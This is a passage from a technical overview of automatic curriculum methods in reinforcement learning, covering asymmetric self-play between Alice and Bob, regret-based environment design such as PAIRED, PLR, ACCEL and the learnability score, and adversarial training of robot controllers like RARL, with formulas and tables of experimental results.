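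If Bob runs out of time, the program sets $t_B$ to the time left in the episode after Alice's turn, $t_{\max}-t_A$. Alice then earns $g(t_{\max}-2t_A)$ as long as this is positive, so each step she takes lowers her reward by $2g$. With a limit of 80 steps and the same $g$, a task that Alice finishes in 10 steps and Bob fails earns her 0.60. One that takes her 30 steps earns 0.20, and one that takes 40 or more earns nothing. Alice does best with the simplest tasks that Bob can't yet do. Once he has learned them, she has to set slightly harder ones, which produces a curriculum.

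Unlike most curiosity rewards, Alice's reward has no term for novelty. She earns it for sending Bob to a place he still has trouble reaching, even if he has seen that place many times. If he forgets a route, Alice can earn the reward for it again.

### Tasks that Alice has already done

Alice can set a task only by carrying it out. In the repeat game, Bob has the same body and starts from the same state, so every task she sets has a solution, and she can't win by setting an impossible one, such as a maze with no exit.

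The proof is weaker in the undo game, because Alice reaches a state without showing that Bob can return from it. If she breaks an egg, for example, Bob can't put it back together. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore limit this version to environments that are reversible or nearly so.

The proof also doesn't rule out Alice being rewarded for luck. Suppose the only action is to throw a die, and Alice throws a four and stops. In the repeat game, Bob has to keep throwing until he gets a four, which takes him 6 throws on average against Alice's 1. With $g=0.01$, Alice earns about 0.05 per episode, and she can keep earning this forever because practice doesn't make Bob better at throwing fours. This is the noisy-TV problem, and it occurs even though every task Alice sets is possible.

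### What Bob has learned at equilibrium

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that at equilibrium Bob can get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. The argument has two parts:

1. Alice earns nothing at equilibrium. If she earned something on a task, Bob would be slower than she was. He could then do better by taking the shortest route, so the two would not be at equilibrium.
2. Bob takes the shortest route everywhere. Suppose he took a longer one between two particular states. If Alice ever set that task, Bob could improve by switching routes. If she never set it, she could start to, take the shortest route herself and earn a positive reward, which part 1 rules out.

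This requires a finite number of states, actions with certain results, and a policy that stores a separate entry for every pair of current state and target. The starting states must also cover the whole environment, and the game must be either the repeat version, or the undo version in a perfectly reversible world. Alice can keep earning reward from the die because its results are uncertain, which violates the second condition.

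Real training also changes policies in small steps. Sukhbaatar and colleagues concede that Bob then learns the shortest routes only for tasks that Alice already sets with some probability, and nothing forces her to set the others. They also say that there is no guarantee when the policies are neural networks instead of tables.

### The 2017 experiments

In most of the experiments, the program mixed self-play episodes with episodes of the target task. The methods used for comparison included the curiosity method VIME and SimHash, which rewards an agent for reaching rarely visited states.

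| Target task | Game | Compared with | Result of self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a given spot in a hallway of 25 positions | undo | plain reinforcement learning; a bonus for rare states; a random Alice | much faster than plain learning, about equal to the bonus; a random Alice did far worse |
| Turn on a light, open a door and reach a flag in a maze | repeat | plain learning; a random Alice | much faster than both |
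| Mountain Car: rock a weak car out of a valley | repeat | VIME; SimHash | about equal to both; plain learning failed |
| SwimmerGather: steer a jointed worm to green apples and away from bombs | undo | VIME; SimHash | earned rewards sooner, ended about equal to SimHash |
| Build soldiers in the strategy game *StarCraft* within 200 steps | repeat | plain learning; a bonus for rare states | faster than both, and a higher final score than the bonus |

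Comparisons with an Alice who acts at random show that the contest between Alice and Bob matters. In the hallway, the random Alice gave Bob some easy practice at first, but her tasks never went far enough for him to learn long trips. In the maze, the trained Alice touched no objects at first, then moved one, and later set tasks that involved two and three, while the random Alice never got beyond one object.

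Bob benefits only if Alice's tasks resemble the target task, and she has no information about the target. In the maze, the light was always off at the start of the target task, so Bob needed to be able to turn it on. When the light was initially off in only 30 percent of self-play episodes, the undo game helped, because Bob often had to turn the light back on. The repeat game did poorly in that setting.

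Sukhbaatar and colleagues count only the target-task episodes, leaving out self-play because it uses no outside reward. This is reasonable if outside rewards are scarce, but less so if simulation is expensive. In one version of the worm experiment, self-play made up 75 percent of the training steps. An agent without self-play could have practiced the target task four times as much in the same number of steps. The curves for VIME and SimHash also came from an earlier paper, so those comparisons are less controlled than the ones with a random Alice.

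### How Alice gets stuck

Alice's reward encourages her to find one very good task, but not a variety of tasks. In the worm experiment, Alice came to prefer one direction, so she mostly taught Bob to swim that way.

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested the same reward in a G-shaped maze and got a worse result. Alice started at the goal and moved a point through the maze, and Bob had to return to the goal from wherever she stopped. Bob learned faster than an agent that started from random positions, but he learned to reach the goal from at most 40 percent of the starting positions.

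Florensa and colleagues give two reasons. First, Alice chose her movements from a single bell curve, which can't favour left and right at once, so she settled on one direction. The 2017 experiments had avoided this limit by splitting continuous movements into separate options. Second, Alice's reward disappears when Bob improves faster than she does. If she needs 20 steps to reach a place from which Bob now returns in 15, she earns zero. When all the nearby places also earn zero, she gets no signal about which way to go.

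They demonstrated this with an artificial Bob who could return from anywhere within a fixed distance of the goal. After 10 rounds, Alice had settled on a small area just outside that distance. When the researchers increased the distance, her reward fell to zero and she stayed in the same area. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that this kind of analysis relies on a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which is unlikely in practice. The objection is fair for the artificial Bob, but the Bob in the G-shaped maze learned in the ordinary way, and Alice still got stuck.

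Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggested using several Alices and penalizing them for behaving alike. Sodhani and Pahuja (2018), in *Memory Augmented Self-Play*, instead gave a single Alice a memory of earlier episodes, because otherwise she can't tell which tasks she has already set. With the memory, the average distance between the start and end of her turns, measured on a two-dimensional map of the states, rose from 0.0192 to 0.1079. In a maze task, the agent's average score after 300,000 episodes was −3.13 with the memory, −3.69 with ordinary self-play and −3.86 without self-play. The memory mostly sped up learning, since by 700,000 episodes the three scores were close, at −2.52, −2.56 and −2.67.

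Every method did badly on their other test, in which the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. The best average score was −569 with the memory, −612 with ordinary self-play and −798 without self-play. By the end of training all three had fallen to about −1,000, the score for failing to finish within 1,000 steps, so Alice's wider range of tasks did not prevent the drop.

### A robot arm that learns from Alice's goals

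*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) used the scheme to train a simulated robot arm. Earlier work had used self-play to supplement training on a target task. Here Bob trained only on Alice's goals, and the researchers then tested Bob on tasks they had designed separately.

The program places objects at random on a table, and Alice moves the arm for a fixed number of steps (100 in the experiments with blocks). The final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Bob starts from the original arrangement and has to bring every object to within 4 centimetres of its goal position and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its goal orientation. An episode contains up to five goals.

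Alice earns 1 point for a valid goal, meaning she moved something and nothing fell off the table. She earns 5 more if Bob fails, and loses 3 if an object ends up outside the area the arm can reach and the camera can see. Bob earns 1 point for each object in place and 5 more when all of them are in place. With one block and a valid goal inside the area, Alice gets 6 and Bob gets 0 if he fails, while Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 6 if he succeeds. The totals are 6 and 7, so this version isn't zero-sum either.

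Plappert and colleagues also tried the 2017 reward for Alice, which is based on the number of steps, and found very similar performance. The pressure towards short tasks evidently wasn't essential here. One likely reason is that Bob could learn from goals that were too hard for him by copying Alice.

When Bob fails, the program adds his goal to the record of Alice's turn, so that it becomes a demonstration of how to reach that goal. It then trains Bob to make Alice's actions more probable, using the loss

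$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_B(a\mid s,g)}{\pi_B^{\text{old}}(a\mid s,g)},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\right)\right].$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $\pi_B$ gives the probability of Alice's action $a$ under Bob's current policy, and $\pi_B^{\text{old}}$ gives it under the policy that collected the data. Once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2, the copying term stops changing the policy, which prevents sudden jumps.

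When Bob succeeds, the program doesn't train him to copy Alice's path, because she may have reached the final state "merely by accident" and by a poor route. This protects the solutions Bob has already found. But if Alice reaches a state by luck and Bob fails to reach it, the program still trains him to copy her path.

The researchers removed one part of the system at a time and measured the effect on four tasks with one or two blocks: pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking.

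| Part removed | Effect on the test tasks |
|---|---|
| Copying Alice | Bob failed all of them |
| The limit on the copying loss | slightly slower learning of lifting and stacking, some instability |
| The rule to copy only after a failure | noticeable instability in flipping |
| Several goals per episode | much slower and less stable learning |

With the full method, Bob learned all four tasks without training on any of them. Plappert and colleagues compared him with agents trained directly on a mixture of the four. The agent without a curriculum learned nothing, as did one whose curriculum gradually increased the share of lifting and stacking. An agent whose curriculum gradually increased distances learned only to push and flip a single block. Combining the two curricula still didn't teach the agent to lift or stack.

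This comparison shows that the whole system works better than hand-made curricula, but it doesn't show that Alice's choice of goals is the reason. The agents trained on hand-made curricula had no demonstrations to copy, and Bob also failed without demonstrations.

There is better evidence that the two learners didn't simply cycle. Each played a fifth of its games against earlier versions of the other, to prevent forgetting. When the researchers paired versions from different stages of training, later Alices set harder goals for the same Bob, and later Bobs solved more of the same Alice's goals.

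In a larger experiment, the table held up to 10 objects of varied shapes, and each policy trained on 256 graphics processors instead of 1. Bob then did reasonably well on many tasks, such as laying a table, with objects he had never seen. He had more trouble with rolling balls, nested arches, and stacks of more than three blocks.

All of this took place in simulation, because Bob has to start from exactly the same state as Alice. Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, later moved the results to a real arm. They let Alice and Bob play in simulation until Alice proposed nothing new and Bob could solve everything. They then froze the basic movements that Bob had learned and trained a new controller to combine them for each of several tasks, such as moving a cube past a wall. These movements worked better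 than those from other skill-learning methods on most of the tasks, and the researchers confirmed that they worked on the real arm for two of the tasks.

### Goals that nobody has reached yet

Alice can set only goals that she is able to reach, so her learning limits Bob's. *It Takes Four to Tango* (Du, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) tested the 2021 version, including the copying, on five simulated control tasks and found that it learned slowly. Early in training, Alice is as unskilled as Bob, and many episodes use simple goals that he has already seen.

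To fix this, they let separate networks choose the goals without having to reach them. Each network's reward is the difference between two students' scores on the same goal. This is a form of regret, which a family of methods also uses to design whole environments. Agents trained this way generally matched or beat the alternatives on goals outside the training range, although the researchers ran each method only three times.

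This removes the guarantee that a goal is possible, and a designer now has to specify the range of allowed goals. Du and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong range by adding a third coordinate that the arm could not reach. This hurt their method, but less than it hurt random goal choice. They left Alice and Bob out of this test because every goal in that game is a state that Alice has reached.

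*Learning with AMIGo* (2020) also describes a teacher that names goals without reaching them. It avoids impossible goals through the reward, which, as *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) states it, is

$$r_{\text{teacher}} = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the student succeeds after more than } t^* \text{ steps},\\ -\beta & \text{if it succeeds sooner or never succeeds.}\end{cases}$$

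This teacher loses $\beta$ when it sets an impossible goal, whereas a plain reward for failure would give it the maximum. But it also loses $\beta$ for a goal the student can't reach yet, even if the student could learn to reach it. The designer also has to decide how many steps make a goal hard enough.

Driving simulators allow a more direct test of whether a task is possible. In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), a teacher controls some of the cars and tries to make the student's cars crash. The teacher then drives every car in the same scene. Its reward is the number of student cars that crashed, minus the number of cars that crash when it drives them all, plus a term for realistic traffic. Before the realism term is added, the teacher gets 1 if one student car crashes where the teacher drives safely, and zero or less if a crash was unavoidable.

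The teacher has an unfair advantage because it can coordinate all the cars when it drives alone and set a trap when the student takes part. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by replaying the same movements for the teacher's cars in both runs. They also propose splitting the teacher into an adversary and a separate demonstrator, which has no more control than the student.

They prove that, at equilibrium, the student crashes in a solvable scene only if every safe solution is much less realistic than the crash. The proof assumes policies that can represent any behaviour, which real networks only approximate. In their experiments, the student had fewer collisions in both ordinary traffic and unusual scenes that it hadn't trained on.

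More recent work applies asymmetric self-play to language models. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) adapts the 2021 scheme so that one language model proposes questions and another tries to answer them. *GASP* (2026) and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cite the 2017 scheme as a forerunner. A language model can write a maths problem without solving it, so these systems need another way to tell whether the problem has an answer.

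## Generating training environments by regret

A generator can also build the whole environment in which another agent trains. For example, it might place the walls and goal of a maze. Unlike Alice in asymmetric self-play, it doesn't have to reach the goal itself. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this problem unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The designer supplies an environment with some settings left open, and the generator fills them in. Each complete set of choices is called a level.

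At the time, researchers mostly used either random levels, a method called domain randomization, or levels from a generator rewarded when the agent fails, a method called minimax training. Neither worked well for mazes. Randomly placed walls rarely form anything like a maze, and a minimax generator learns to wall off the goal, so the agent fails every time and learns nothing.

### A second agent that attempts the same level

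Dennis and colleagues solved this by adding a third learner. Their method, PAIRED, has a generator that builds levels, a protagonist, which is the agent the designer wants to train, and an antagonist, which attempts the same levels on the generator's behalf. If $U_\theta$ is an agent's score on level $\theta$, the generator's reward is

$$r = U_\theta(\text{antagonist}) - U_\theta(\text{protagonist}).$$

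Suppose reaching the goal scores 1 and failing scores 0. The table compares this reward with a plain reward for the protagonist's failure.

| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Reward for failure | Regret reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both agents solve it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist solves it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the generator is rewarded when the protagonist fails, the first and third mazes give it the same reward until the protagonist starts to solve the third. The generator therefore settles on mazes with no route, just as a curious agent settles on the coin. If the reward is regret instead, only the third maze gives the generator a positive reward.

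In the experiments, both agents attempted each maze several times, and the generator's reward was the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. An agent that reached the goal after $M$ of $T$ allowed steps scored $1-0.9M/T$. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist scores 0.91 if it solves a maze in 25 steps and 0.55 if it takes 125. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the generator gets a higher reward for the shorter one. As with Alice, this reward leads to a curriculum of gradually harder mazes.

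The game is zero-sum if the protagonist's reward is the negative of the generator's. Dennis and colleagues used this version in their transfer tests on new mazes. But agents learned to solve longer mazes when they trained on the ordinary maze score, which makes the game no longer zero-sum. The researchers suspect that regret is a noisy reward for an agent because it also depends on how well the other agent did.

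### The minimax-regret guarantee

The true regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level is the best score that any policy could get there, minus the score of $\pi$:

$$\operatorname{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi).$$

A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has such a policy at equilibrium if the generator and the antagonist make the best possible joint reply to it.

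The proof treats the generator and the antagonist as one player, which chooses both a level and a policy for that level. This combined player and the protagonist then play a two-player zero-sum game. The combined player's best reply to any protagonist is the level where the protagonist's regret is largest, together with an optimal policy for that level, so the antagonist's lead over the protagonist equals the true regret. At equilibrium, each player's strategy minimizes its worst possible loss. The protagonist's loss is its regret, so its strategy minimizes its maximum regret.

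An example from the paper's appendix shows why a designer might want such a policy. Suppose success scores between 75 and 100, failure scores 0 or less, and there are five levels. One policy scores 75 on every level. Another scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, where a different policy could have scored 100. Training on random levels favours the second policy, whose average is 80. But minimax regret favours the first policy, which never fails, because its largest regret is 25 and the second policy's is 100.

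Minimax training fails in a different way. Suppose one of two levels is impossible. One policy scores 0 on both levels, and another scores 100 on the possible level and −1 on the impossible one. Minimax training selects the first policy because its worst score is higher, even though it never succeeds. Minimax regret selects the second because its largest regret is only 1, while the first policy's is 100.

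The general result assumes that the gap between the lowest successful score and the highest failing score is larger than the spread of scores within either group, and that a single policy succeeds on every solvable level. That policy's regret is then always smaller than the gap, whereas any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap. So every minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable level.

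Training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. As with GANs, gradient-based learners can keep circling it. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm that provably converges in the zero-sum setting, and report that it outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments.

The condition about joint replies also matters, because without it Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. That can be true even when neither agent has learned anything. Suppose both agents stand still in every maze, and the generator builds one with no route to the goal. The generator gains nothing by opening a route, because the antagonist wouldn't take it. Learning to walk wouldn't help the antagonist either, since it couldn't reach the goal. These strategies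 are therefore an equilibrium.

### Results on new mazes

In the maze experiments, the generator placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid of 13 by 13 free tiles. The agents saw only a 5 by 5 patch of the grid, so they had to explore. Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists, without further training, on human-designed mazes. They trained each method five times and ran 10 trials per training run on each maze.

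PAIRED agents did better than the others on two test mazes but still failed most trials. They solved the one called Labyrinth in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained with minimax and none for those trained on random levels. They solved the other, called Maze, in 18 percent of trials, and the other agents never did. All the methods did well on easier tests, such as a grid with an unusual number of scattered blocks, although minimax training was clearly worse on one of these.

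The result also depended on how the generator placed the blocks. In another version, the generator chose what to put on each tile of the grid in turn. The agents it trained solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 in the main version. The researchers attribute this to the untrained generator building mostly impossible mazes. Neither agent can learn from these, so the generator gets no reward to improve on.

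### The antagonist as a poor estimate

The guarantee assumes that the antagonist gets the best possible score. In practice the antagonist is still learning, so the generator gets zero reward for a solvable maze that neither agent has solved, the same as for a maze with no route. If the antagonist stops improving, the mazes may stop getting harder.

Dennis and colleagues tried to prevent this with a population of agents, measuring regret as the gap between the best agent's score and the average score. They also tried a pair of agents in which whichever was doing better served as the antagonist. Both versions beat random levels and minimax training on the difficult mazes, but neither did as well as the original. The researchers point out that the generator can't coordinate with an antagonist that keeps changing.

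A program could also measure regret directly by training a new policy to its best performance on each level. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FARR, a method that does this, and notes that it takes a lot of computation when each policy needs long training. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) keeps PAIRED's antagonist, but adds a bonus for varied choices and has one agent copy the other's behaviour. According to the paper, these changes made PAIRED comparable to the best methods of the time on car racing, mazes and a two-dimensional walking robot.

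Even a better estimate of regret would not show how much an agent can learn now, because regret measures how far the agent is from the best score. *PACE* (2026) argues that PAIRED therefore tends to choose levels beyond the agent's current ability. The paper proposes a kind of progress reward instead. The program makes a trial update on a level, scores the level by the change in the agent's parameters, and then discards the update. This method needs no antagonist, but the parameters can change without the agent improving.

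### Regret that no agent can remove

Training can stall even if the program measures regret perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end in one maze and at the right end in the other, and the agent can't see which maze it is in. Reaching the goal scores 1 and choosing the wrong end scores −1.

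The agent can do no better than guess, which gives it an average score of 0. A policy designed for one particular maze would score 1, so the agent's regret is 1 in both mazes, and it can't reduce its regret in one without raising it in the other. Suppose the generator can also build ordinary mazes, where success scores 0.9 and failure scores 0, so regret is at most 0.9. A generator that maximizes regret will then build only T-mazes, half of each kind, and the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. This is another form of the noisy-TV problem, because the correct turn in a T-maze is random to an agent that can't see the goal.

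Beukman and colleagues confirmed this in several experiments. In one, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the program could show or hide the answer. Scores were ten times larger when the answer was hidden, so those levels had the highest regret. An agent trained on high-regret levels guessed correctly about once in 64 tries when the answer was hidden, the best possible rate. Its policy satisfied the minimax-regret guarantee, but it also failed when the answer was visible, because it had almost never trained on such levels.

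Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages. After a fixed period on the levels with the highest regret, it starts a new collection, leaving out any level that looks the same to the agent as one from an earlier stage. It then trains the agent only in situations that distinguish the new levels from the earlier ones, which keeps earlier behaviour roughly intact. In the lever game, ReMiDi matched the other agent on hidden answers and was always right on visible ones.

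Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to contain regret that no agent can remove. They concede that such regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those, one policy could do well on every level. They add that the crude regret estimates in common use may also have hidden the problem. ReMiDi is also limited in practice because it requires knowing in advance which sequences of observations can occur on which levels.

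### Selecting and editing levels

Many of PAIRED's successors have no learned generator. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which Minqi Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, generates levels at random and keeps the useful ones:

1. The program creates random levels, and the agent tries them.
2. It gives each level a score that is meant to estimate the agent's regret.
3. It stores the highest-scoring levels in a buffer.
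4. It trains the agent on levels from the buffer, favouring those with high scores and those it hasn't used for a while.

A later version, robust PLR, scores the random levels but trains the agent only on levels from the buffer. ACCEL, which Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels and scores the results. A maze can then become harder one wall at a time, without a generator that has to learn to build it. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) describes a hybrid called REPAIRED that combines PAIRED's generator with replay. It also mentions a problem similar to generator collapse, in which these methods keep choosing similar levels, and two later methods that counteract it by rewarding variety or novelty.

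PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist either, so they estimate regret from the agent's own record. Many reinforcement-learning agents include a value network, which predicts the score still to come from the current observation $o_t$. One common estimate, called MaxMC, compares these predictions with the highest score $R_{\max}$ that the agent has ever achieved on the level:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big).$$

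Another, positive value loss, measures how much better things went than the value network had predicted, and ignores the times they went worse.

Both depend on good predictions. Suppose an agent scores 1 on a maze every time, but its value network always predicts 0.6. The maze gets a MaxMC score of 0.4, although the agent's regret is zero. Now suppose the agent has never solved a second maze, and the network correctly predicts 0. That maze gets a score of zero, although the agent's regret is 1 if the maze can be solved.

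### What regret estimates actually select

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether this happens in practice, mainly using JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot steers towards a goal using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved, and compared each level's regret estimates with the agent's success rate $p$.

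MaxMC tended to be slightly higher on levels that the agent solved more often. Regret should instead fall as the success rate $p$ rises, because it equals $1-p$ on a solvable level where success scores 1 and failure 0. Positive value loss was somewhat better at finding levels that the agent solved only some of the time, but it varied so much that it was also high on levels the agent had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network is the cause, because the robot sees too little of its surroundings for the network to predict its score well.

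They propose replacing regret with a learnability score, $p(1-p)$. Here $p$ is the chance that the agent solves a level and so has a success to learn from, and $1-p$ is how much that chance could still improve. The score is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 10 or 90 percent of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues had shown that, in two simple learning problems, training on the task with the highest $p(1-p)$ gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

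The score has an unexpected connection to PAIRED. Suppose the antagonist is exactly as good as the protagonist and makes two attempts at a level. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^2$, and subtracting the protagonist's average score of $p$ gives

$$1-(1-p)^2-p = p(1-p).$$

In this case, the true difference between the agents is zero, and the generator's expected reward is the learnability score.

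The difference between the two kinds of score shows up in the levels that each method stored. The figures below are averages over training.

| Levels | Average success rate | Median success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, positive value loss | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, positive value loss | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
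| Random levels | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Highest learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

PLR and ACCEL were meant to find levels where the agent did badly, but they mostly stored levels it could already solve. The stored levels were hardly more learnable than random ones.

### Training on learnable levels

Rutherford and colleagues built a method called Sampling For Learnability (SFL) on this score. In JaxNav, SFL runs the current agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 100 with the highest learnability and trains the agent on those for 50 updates. It then repeats the process with new levels.

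To test robustness, the researchers sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones on which each agent did worst, and ran the agent on those again, because an agent's worst results are partly bad luck. In the single-robot version of JaxNav, the methods were close on average over all levels, but SFL was clearly better than PLR, ACCEL and training on random levels on each agent's worst levels. SFL also did best on the worst levels in a standard maze task, and best overall in JaxNav with four robots.

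Rutherford and colleagues also trained an agent on the levels with the highest $1-p$, after removing every unsolvable one. On solvable levels this score is close to true regret, and the agent did as well as one trained with SFL. The idea behind PAIRED therefore seems sound, and its weakness seems to be how it estimates regret. But a designer wouldn't normally know which levels are unsolvable. When the researchers left those levels in, the agent did poorly because the score favoured them, which is the original problem with minimax training.

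Learnability avoids unsolvable levels, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* criticizes it because it can't distinguish them from levels that are too hard for now. If an agent solves a level once in 100 attempts, for example, there is about a 90 percent chance that 10 trial attempts will all fail and the level will get a score of zero.

Luck causes the opposite error. An agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so both T-mazes get the maximum score of 0.25 as long as it keeps guessing. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to environments without randomness, where each attempt either succeeds or fails. This rules out random events such as dice rolls but still allows levels with a hidden goal. Their method also needs many extra attempts to score levels, which is practical in a fast simulator but may not be elsewhere.

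Other researchers have since adopted the score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to choose levels, and *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses it to check whether an agent's tasks are the right difficulty. Language models that write their own problems often get a similar reward for writing problems of intermediate difficulty.

### Tests in 2026

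The latest results are mixed. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that in simulated driving, agents trained on scenarios selected by PLR needed a billion fewer steps, or 77 percent less training time, to reach a 99 percent success rate on test scenarios than agents trained on random ones.

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, made a broader comparison of 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. A level consisted of eight numbers, such as the slope of the ground and the height of the stairs. They trained each robot five times with each method. The table gives success rates for two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour, on random terrain at a quarter of the full difficulty and on kinds of terrain that no robot had trained on.

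| Training levels | Go1, random | Go1, new kinds | Barkour, random | Barkour, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, all easy | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Robust PLR with learnability score | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |
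| Step-by-step difficulty rule | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |

PAIRED did poorly even though its antagonist doubled the amount of simulation. It was among the best methods only for Spot, one of the five robots, on random terrain at this difficulty, where all 14 methods were within 3.8 percentage points of one another. Having the protagonist copy the antagonist, one of the fixes from 2023, changed PAIRED's success on this terrain by at most 1.3 points. Having each agent copy the other gave the best results on Spot, but training collapsed on another robot, with 0.2 percent success.

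The second row is the most awkward result for this approach, because these two robots did better on random terrain when trained on easy random levels than when trained with PLR, ACCEL or PAIRED. Some of the benefit that earlier studies credited to careful selection may therefore have come from starting with easy levels, as ACCEL also does. Selection helped more on new kinds of terrain, where ACCEL beat easy random levels by 6.5 points on Go1 and 10 points on Barkour.

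The rule in the last row, which roboticists already use, was most often among the best methods across all the robots and tests, though it doesn't estimate regret. It makes the terrain harder when at least half of the simulated robots succeed, and easier when they don't get far enough. This keeps the success rate near one half, where the learnability score is highest.

The learnability score itself had no consistent advantage. In the PLR buffer, it made little difference on random terrain and helped on Barkour's new terrain. But on another robot, a variant of ACCEL that used the score had 83.8 percent success, compared with 90.5 percent for ordinary ACCEL. These experiments didn't test the full SFL method, which replaces all its stored levels at regular intervals. The robots in the table were still improving when training ended after a billion steps, so a longer run could change the ranking.

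## Training against an adversary in robot control and Go

A generator that designs mazes finishes before the other agent starts. In robot control and board games, the generator can act during the episode, pushing a robot as it walks or answering each move of a Go program. Training against such an opponent has so far mostly made systems robust against similar opponents, though researchers hope it will also help them cope with difficulties they have never met.

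### Forces on a simulated robot

A controller that learns in a simulator often fails on a real robot, because the simulator models things such as friction inaccurately. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats these errors as extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force dragging on the robot's feet. Its method, RARL, trains a protagonist that controls the robot and an adversary that applies forces to chosen points on its body. If the protagonist earns $r_t$ at a step, the adversary earns $-r_t$, so the game is zero-sum.

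The program trains the protagonist for several rounds against a fixed adversary, then freezes the protagonist and trains the adversary, and repeats. The designer limits how hard the adversary can push. With a limit of zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with no limit the adversary could always stop the protagonist from doing the task. Unlike RARL, the usual training of image classifiers on altered pictures has no learned generator, since the program works out each alteration separately.

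Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks, including a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The adversaries learned sensible tactics. For example, when the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up.

For each task, the researchers trained 50 policies with different random starts. When they changed the robot's mass, the RARL policies did better than ordinary ones on all four tasks where mass mattered. When they changed the friction, the RARL policies' scores fell less than those of the ordinary policies, which fell sharply. With no disturbance, RARL's best policy still scored higher on two of the five tasks. It scored 5,444 on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, against 5,093 for ordinary training, and 5,854 against 5,418 on the walker.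 On the other three tasks, the best policies were about equal. But the ordinary policies had trained without disturbances, so this comparison doesn't show how much a learned adversary adds over random pushes.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky, Du and colleagues got weaker results than RARL with an adversary that added its own commands to the robot's motor commands, at up to a quarter of their strength. Averaged over a range of masses and frictions, training against this adversary lowered the hopper's reward by 7 percent and changed the rewards of two other robots by about 1 percent or less. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL did better because its designers carefully chose where the forces would act.

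### How taking turns can fail

Gradient training can make two opponents cycle, as it does in GANs. In robot control it can also make the robot itself unstable. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL in the linear-quadratic case, a standard setting in control theory. The next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and the costs are quadratic. In one of their examples, the state is a single number $x$:

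$$x_{t+1} = 2.7\,x_t - 0.45\,u_t - 0.15\,w_t.$$

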